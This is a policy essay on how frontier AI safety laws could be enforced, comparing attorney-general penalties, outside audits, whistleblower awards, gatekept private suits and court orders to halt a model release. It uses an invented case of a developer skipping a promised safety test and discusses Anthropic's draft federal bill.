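The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner explained the main danger of paying people to enforce the law in a 1975 article, *The Private Enforcement of Law*. Catching violators is expensive, but raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government can save money by catching few violators and fining them heavily. If it wants a violation to cost a company $1 million on average, it can set the fine at $10 million and catch one violator in ten.

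Suppose the government sets a $10 million fine and expects to catch 10 percent of violators, so a violation costs $1 million on average. If whoever catches the violator keeps the fine, more people will investigate, and the chance of getting caught might rise to 40 percent. A violation would then cost $4 million on average, four times what the government intended, and cautious companies would start avoiding lawful conduct that a court might mistake for a violation. A public agency doesn't have this problem, because it can keep the fine high without hiring more investigators.

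The usual solution to excessive private enforcement is to pay the enforcer less than the violator owes, as the False Claims Act does. The economist Mitchell Polinsky pointed out in 1980 that private enforcement can also fall short, because nobody will spend more on catching a violator than the fine is worth. Too little enforcement is the likelier problem under SB 53. Proving that a developer skipped a test could easily cost more than the $1 million maximum penalty, in which case a private enforcer would lose money even if they kept all of it.

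### California's labor-code suits

California has tested this theory since 2004 with its Private Attorneys General Act, which lets an employee sue on the state's behalf for labor-code violations against the whole workforce. The usual penalty was $100 per employee for each pay period. A company with 500 employees and 26 pay periods a year could owe $1.3 million for leaving one required item off its pay stubs. The state took 75 percent of the penalties and employees got the rest.

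An employee must notify California's labor agency and wait about two months before suing, so the agency can investigate first. But the state assigned almost no staff to this work, and the agency hardly ever investigated. Employees were sending about 6,000 notices a year by the mid-2010s, and the state estimated in 2016 that it had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1 percent of the notices it had ever received.

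Business groups qualified a measure for the November 2024 ballot that would have replaced the act, but withdrew it that summer in exchange for a reform. Employees can now generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves. An employer that took reasonable steps to comply before getting a notice, such as auditing its payroll, owes at most 15 percent of the penalty, and one that does so within 60 days of the notice owes at most 30 percent. For the company with the defective pay stubs, the maximum would fall from $1.3 million to $195,000 or $390,000. The reform also made it easier for employers to correct mistakes and raised employees' share of the penalties to 35 percent.

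Lawyers still send the agency thousands of notices a year, and it isn't known whether employers break the labor code less often. But the discount for employers that audit themselves is a good idea because it gives them a reason to look for their own violations and, unlike the immunity in Illinois's SB 3444, doesn't take away anyone's claim for compensation.

### Paying for information instead of lawsuits

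A government can also pay people for evidence while keeping the decision to sue for itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. By September 2024, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. It received about 25,000 tips in the year ending that month, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

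Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light. They found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they can often earn a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14 percent in industries where they usually can't. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

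Whistleblower awards would suit frontier AI because the people who know about a skipped test mostly work for the developer. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation but offers them no award. Under the SEC's formula, a $1 million penalty would produce no award because the sanction must exceed that amount. If the penalty were 1 percent of annual revenue, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would owe $200 million, and an employee who reported the skipped test could receive at least $20 million. That might persuade someone to report even if they expected never to work in the industry again.

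An award for tips makes violations more likely to be detected without giving anyone the power to sue or stop a release. Its weakness is that the official who receives a tip can ignore it.

### Agencies as gatekeepers

Private suits can make up for a weak agency, but they can also override its sensible decisions not to prosecute, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work. Engstrom's *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013) and Stephenson's *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005) propose keeping the suits but letting an agency control them.

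Stephenson would let the agency decide whether private people can sue when a statute doesn't clearly settle the question. An agency could then allow private suits over violations it has trouble finding, and stop allowing them if lawyers abused them. Stephenson based this proposal on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear federal statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so Congress would now have to give an agency this power explicitly.

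David Freeman Engstrom considers both general rules for whole classes of suits and decisions about single cases. An ideal agency gatekeeper would take over the strong cases, end the harmful ones and leave the rest to private lawyers. But Engstrom warns that a real agency may fall short because it may lack the skill or staff, the industry may capture it, and politicians may pressure it.

Engstrom's proposal for job discrimination suits shows how much an agency's staffing matters. Workers must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before suing, and the commission receives tens of thousands of charges a year. Engstrom would have the commission stop processing these charges and instead screen a new kind of suit over discrimination that affects many workers at once, so that it makes fewer but more important decisions.

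Many agencies already depend on private complaints. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* examines more than 80 agency-run tribunals and finds that agencies rarely enforce the law there on their own. In a response to that article, Barnett (2019) infers that relying only on public or only on private enforcement is unlikely to be the best choice.

Staffing would be a smaller problem for frontier AI than for labor law because so few companies train the most powerful models. An attorney general might get a few dozen notices a year instead of 6,000. Capture and politics would be harder to deal with, and much depends on what happens if the attorney general does nothing. If a suit may proceed unless the attorney general objects, an idle office doesn't block it, as happened with California's labor agency. But if a suit needs permission, an office that is idle or friendly to the companies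 can block it by not acting. Letting suits proceed by default seems better for a safety law whose main weakness is a reluctant enforcer, particularly if the attorney general has to publish reasons for dismissing a case.

### One skipped test under five designs

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion promises in its framework to test whether a new model could help criminals attack hospitals. Testing would delay the release and cost $10 million, so the developer skips it. The untested model carries a 2 percent chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals in several states and does $2 billion in harm. Skipping the tests therefore saves the developer $10 million and creates $40 million in expected harm. These figures and the probabilities that follow are invented.

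If only the attorney general can enforce the law and the penalty is SB 53's maximum of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of being penalized has an expected cost to the developer of $100,000. If the penalty were instead 1 percent of revenue, or $200 million, the same chance would have an expected cost of $20 million, and the developer would run the tests. The simplest improvement to the state laws would therefore be a larger fine. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals published in June, recommends penalties that scale with global revenue.

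Outside audits make deterrence depend less on the attorney general. If auditors find 80 percent of skipped tests and the state pursues half of those, the expected penalty at 1 percent of revenue is $80 million. If the state pursues only a tenth, it is $16 million, which is still more than the tests cost. With a $1 million maximum, though, the expected penalty is only $400,000 even if the state pursues half. Illinois has required outside audits without raising the fine.

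The audits also have to be honest. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the House draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to LawAI, one section of that draft would have a federal center run a system in which independent companies regularly assess whether developers do enough to address their risks. Anthropic suggests rating the evaluators and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. Random assignment is probably the best protection against developers shopping for lenient auditors, but no state requires it.

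Private suits that allow damages but not injunctions would also deter this developer. If the victims had an even chance of winning after an attack, the developer's expected liability would be $20 million. These suits don't require an official to act and can't delay a release. But like any liability, they deter much less if the developer underestimates the danger or couldn't pay for the harm even with insurance.

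No AI safety law yet allows private suits that the attorney general screens first, but a legislature could build such a system from parts of older statutes. An employee, customer or watchdog group with evidence of a skipped test would notify the attorney general, who would have 60 days to take over the case or have it dismissed. If the attorney general did neither, the plaintiff could sue on the state's behalf. The court could impose the penalty and order the developer to run the tests, but couldn't order it to withdraw the model. The first suit would block any others over the same violation. If employees, customers and watchdog groups detected 40 percent of skipped tests and won half their cases, a penalty of 1 percent of revenue would cost the developer $40 million on average.

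Under this design, The Midas Project could have sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex after California's attorney general had let 60 days pass without acting. It might well have lost, since OpenAI's framework was ambiguous. But a judge would have decided what the framework meant, and other developers would have learned how courts read such promises. However, developers would respond by promising less, so the legislature would have to require particular tests instead of letting developers choose.

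### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The remaining design lets the government stop a release, but only if it first proves a great deal. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill of this kind in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

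Only the Commerce Department could seek the order blocking a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examined the model. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves and accept payment from the developer. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

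The hospital attack is large enough to meet the threshold, but the department would probably lose because it would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. A 2 percent chance that some unknown criminal will misuse the model doesn't sound imminent. The best evidence of the danger would also have come from the tests the developer skipped, so this standard makes it easier to stop a developer that tests its model and finds something alarming than one that doesn't test.

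Anthropic's June framework includes a better option, which would let an agency act when a developer hasn't completed a required evaluation or the evaluator didn't have enough time or access. The agency could then seek a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. It would only have to show that a report was missing or inadequate. That is far easier to prove than a future catastrophe, and the developer can correct it.

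Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft directs the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. That is a fair criticism of the wording, though a judge would reach that step only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin's other complaint is more serious. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so nobody else could act if the Commerce Department refused to. That might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

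Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes this reply and rejects it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He thinks the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

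Both of them cite American workplace safety law, under which the Labor Department can ask a judge to stop an imminently dangerous practice. The judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first notifying the employer. So an agency can act quickly and still go through a court.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's preemption language, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further after setting out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a December 7 post, he conceded that the preemption terms were too broad, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). He said Anthropic would support mandatory audits, evaluators with access like an employee's, and a power to hold models back on safety grounds, with federal law mainly setting a minimum for the states.

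| Design | Expected cost of skipping a $10 million test | Who can act | Can it halt a release? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-general-only penalty, $1 million maximum | $100,000 | One official in each state | No | Deterrence whenever the gain exceeds $1 million |
| Outside audits, with a penalty of 1 percent of revenue | $80 million, or $16 million with a passive official | One official in each state | No | Reliability, if developers can pick lenient auditors |
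| Court order on proof of imminent catastrophe | Little, unless the government can prove the danger in time | The Commerce Department | Yes | Action against dangers that nobody has tested for |
| Private suits for damages, no injunctions | $20 million | Anyone injured | No | Deterrence of harm that is too large to pay for or hard to trace |
| Gatekept private suits, with a penalty of 1 percent of revenue | $40 million | Anyone with evidence, unless the state dismisses the case | No | The attorney general's freedom to ignore a violation quietly |

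A legislature can combine rows of the table. Audits and gatekept suits rely on the same penalty, and neither prevents victims from suing for damages. Together, the three would deter the developer in this example even if the attorney general did nothing. None of them would stop a developer that was willing to pay, or one that sincerely believed its model was safe.

### When the government should be able to block a release

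A power to block is easiest to defend when the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterward. Suppose a two-week halt would cost the developer of a model that earns $500 million a month about $230 million. The halt is worth that cost if *q* > *C*/*H*, where *q* is the chance that it prevents a disaster, *C* is the cost of the halt and *H* is the harm. That threshold is only about 1 in 4,300 for a $1 trillion disaster, but nearly 12 percent for the $2 billion hospital attack. Lost revenue is a crude measure of what a halt costs society, but the gap is so wide that a better measure would still show that emergency orders make sense for catastrophes and seldom for anything smaller.

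An order to finish a missing test is different because the developer decides how long it lasts. In the hospital example, the tests cost $10 million and the expected harm without them is $40 million, so holding the model until the developer runs them is worthwhile even without an emergency.

The federal government has already blocked models without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law. The Cato Institute objects that the administration gave no public explanation. Mowshowitz, who wants a strong power to block models, also thinks this was a terrible way to use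 one. A statute that set out the grounds for an order and gave the developer a quick hearing would restrain officials more than the present arrangement.

Officials can use the threat of a block to extract concessions, just as a neighbor can under CEQA. A president who dislikes a company could block its best model until the company changed its politics. This danger explains much of the caution in Anthropic's draft. But it is easier to limit one official's power than the power of millions of potential plaintiffs. In the June framework, Anthropic suggests that an emergency order should lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it, that the agency should act only on listed violations, and that it should have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike. A developer that met the conditions could then release its model without worrying about another lawsuit.

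If only one official can enforce the law, that official may refuse to do so. Congress could let state attorneys general ask the same federal court for an order, under the same standard of proof. Several dozen officials could then act if the federal government wouldn't, and one court could hear their requests together. A developer would face more potential opponents than under Anthropic's draft, but none of them could sell a promise not to sue. A rival company or an angry neighbor would have to persuade one of these officials to act.
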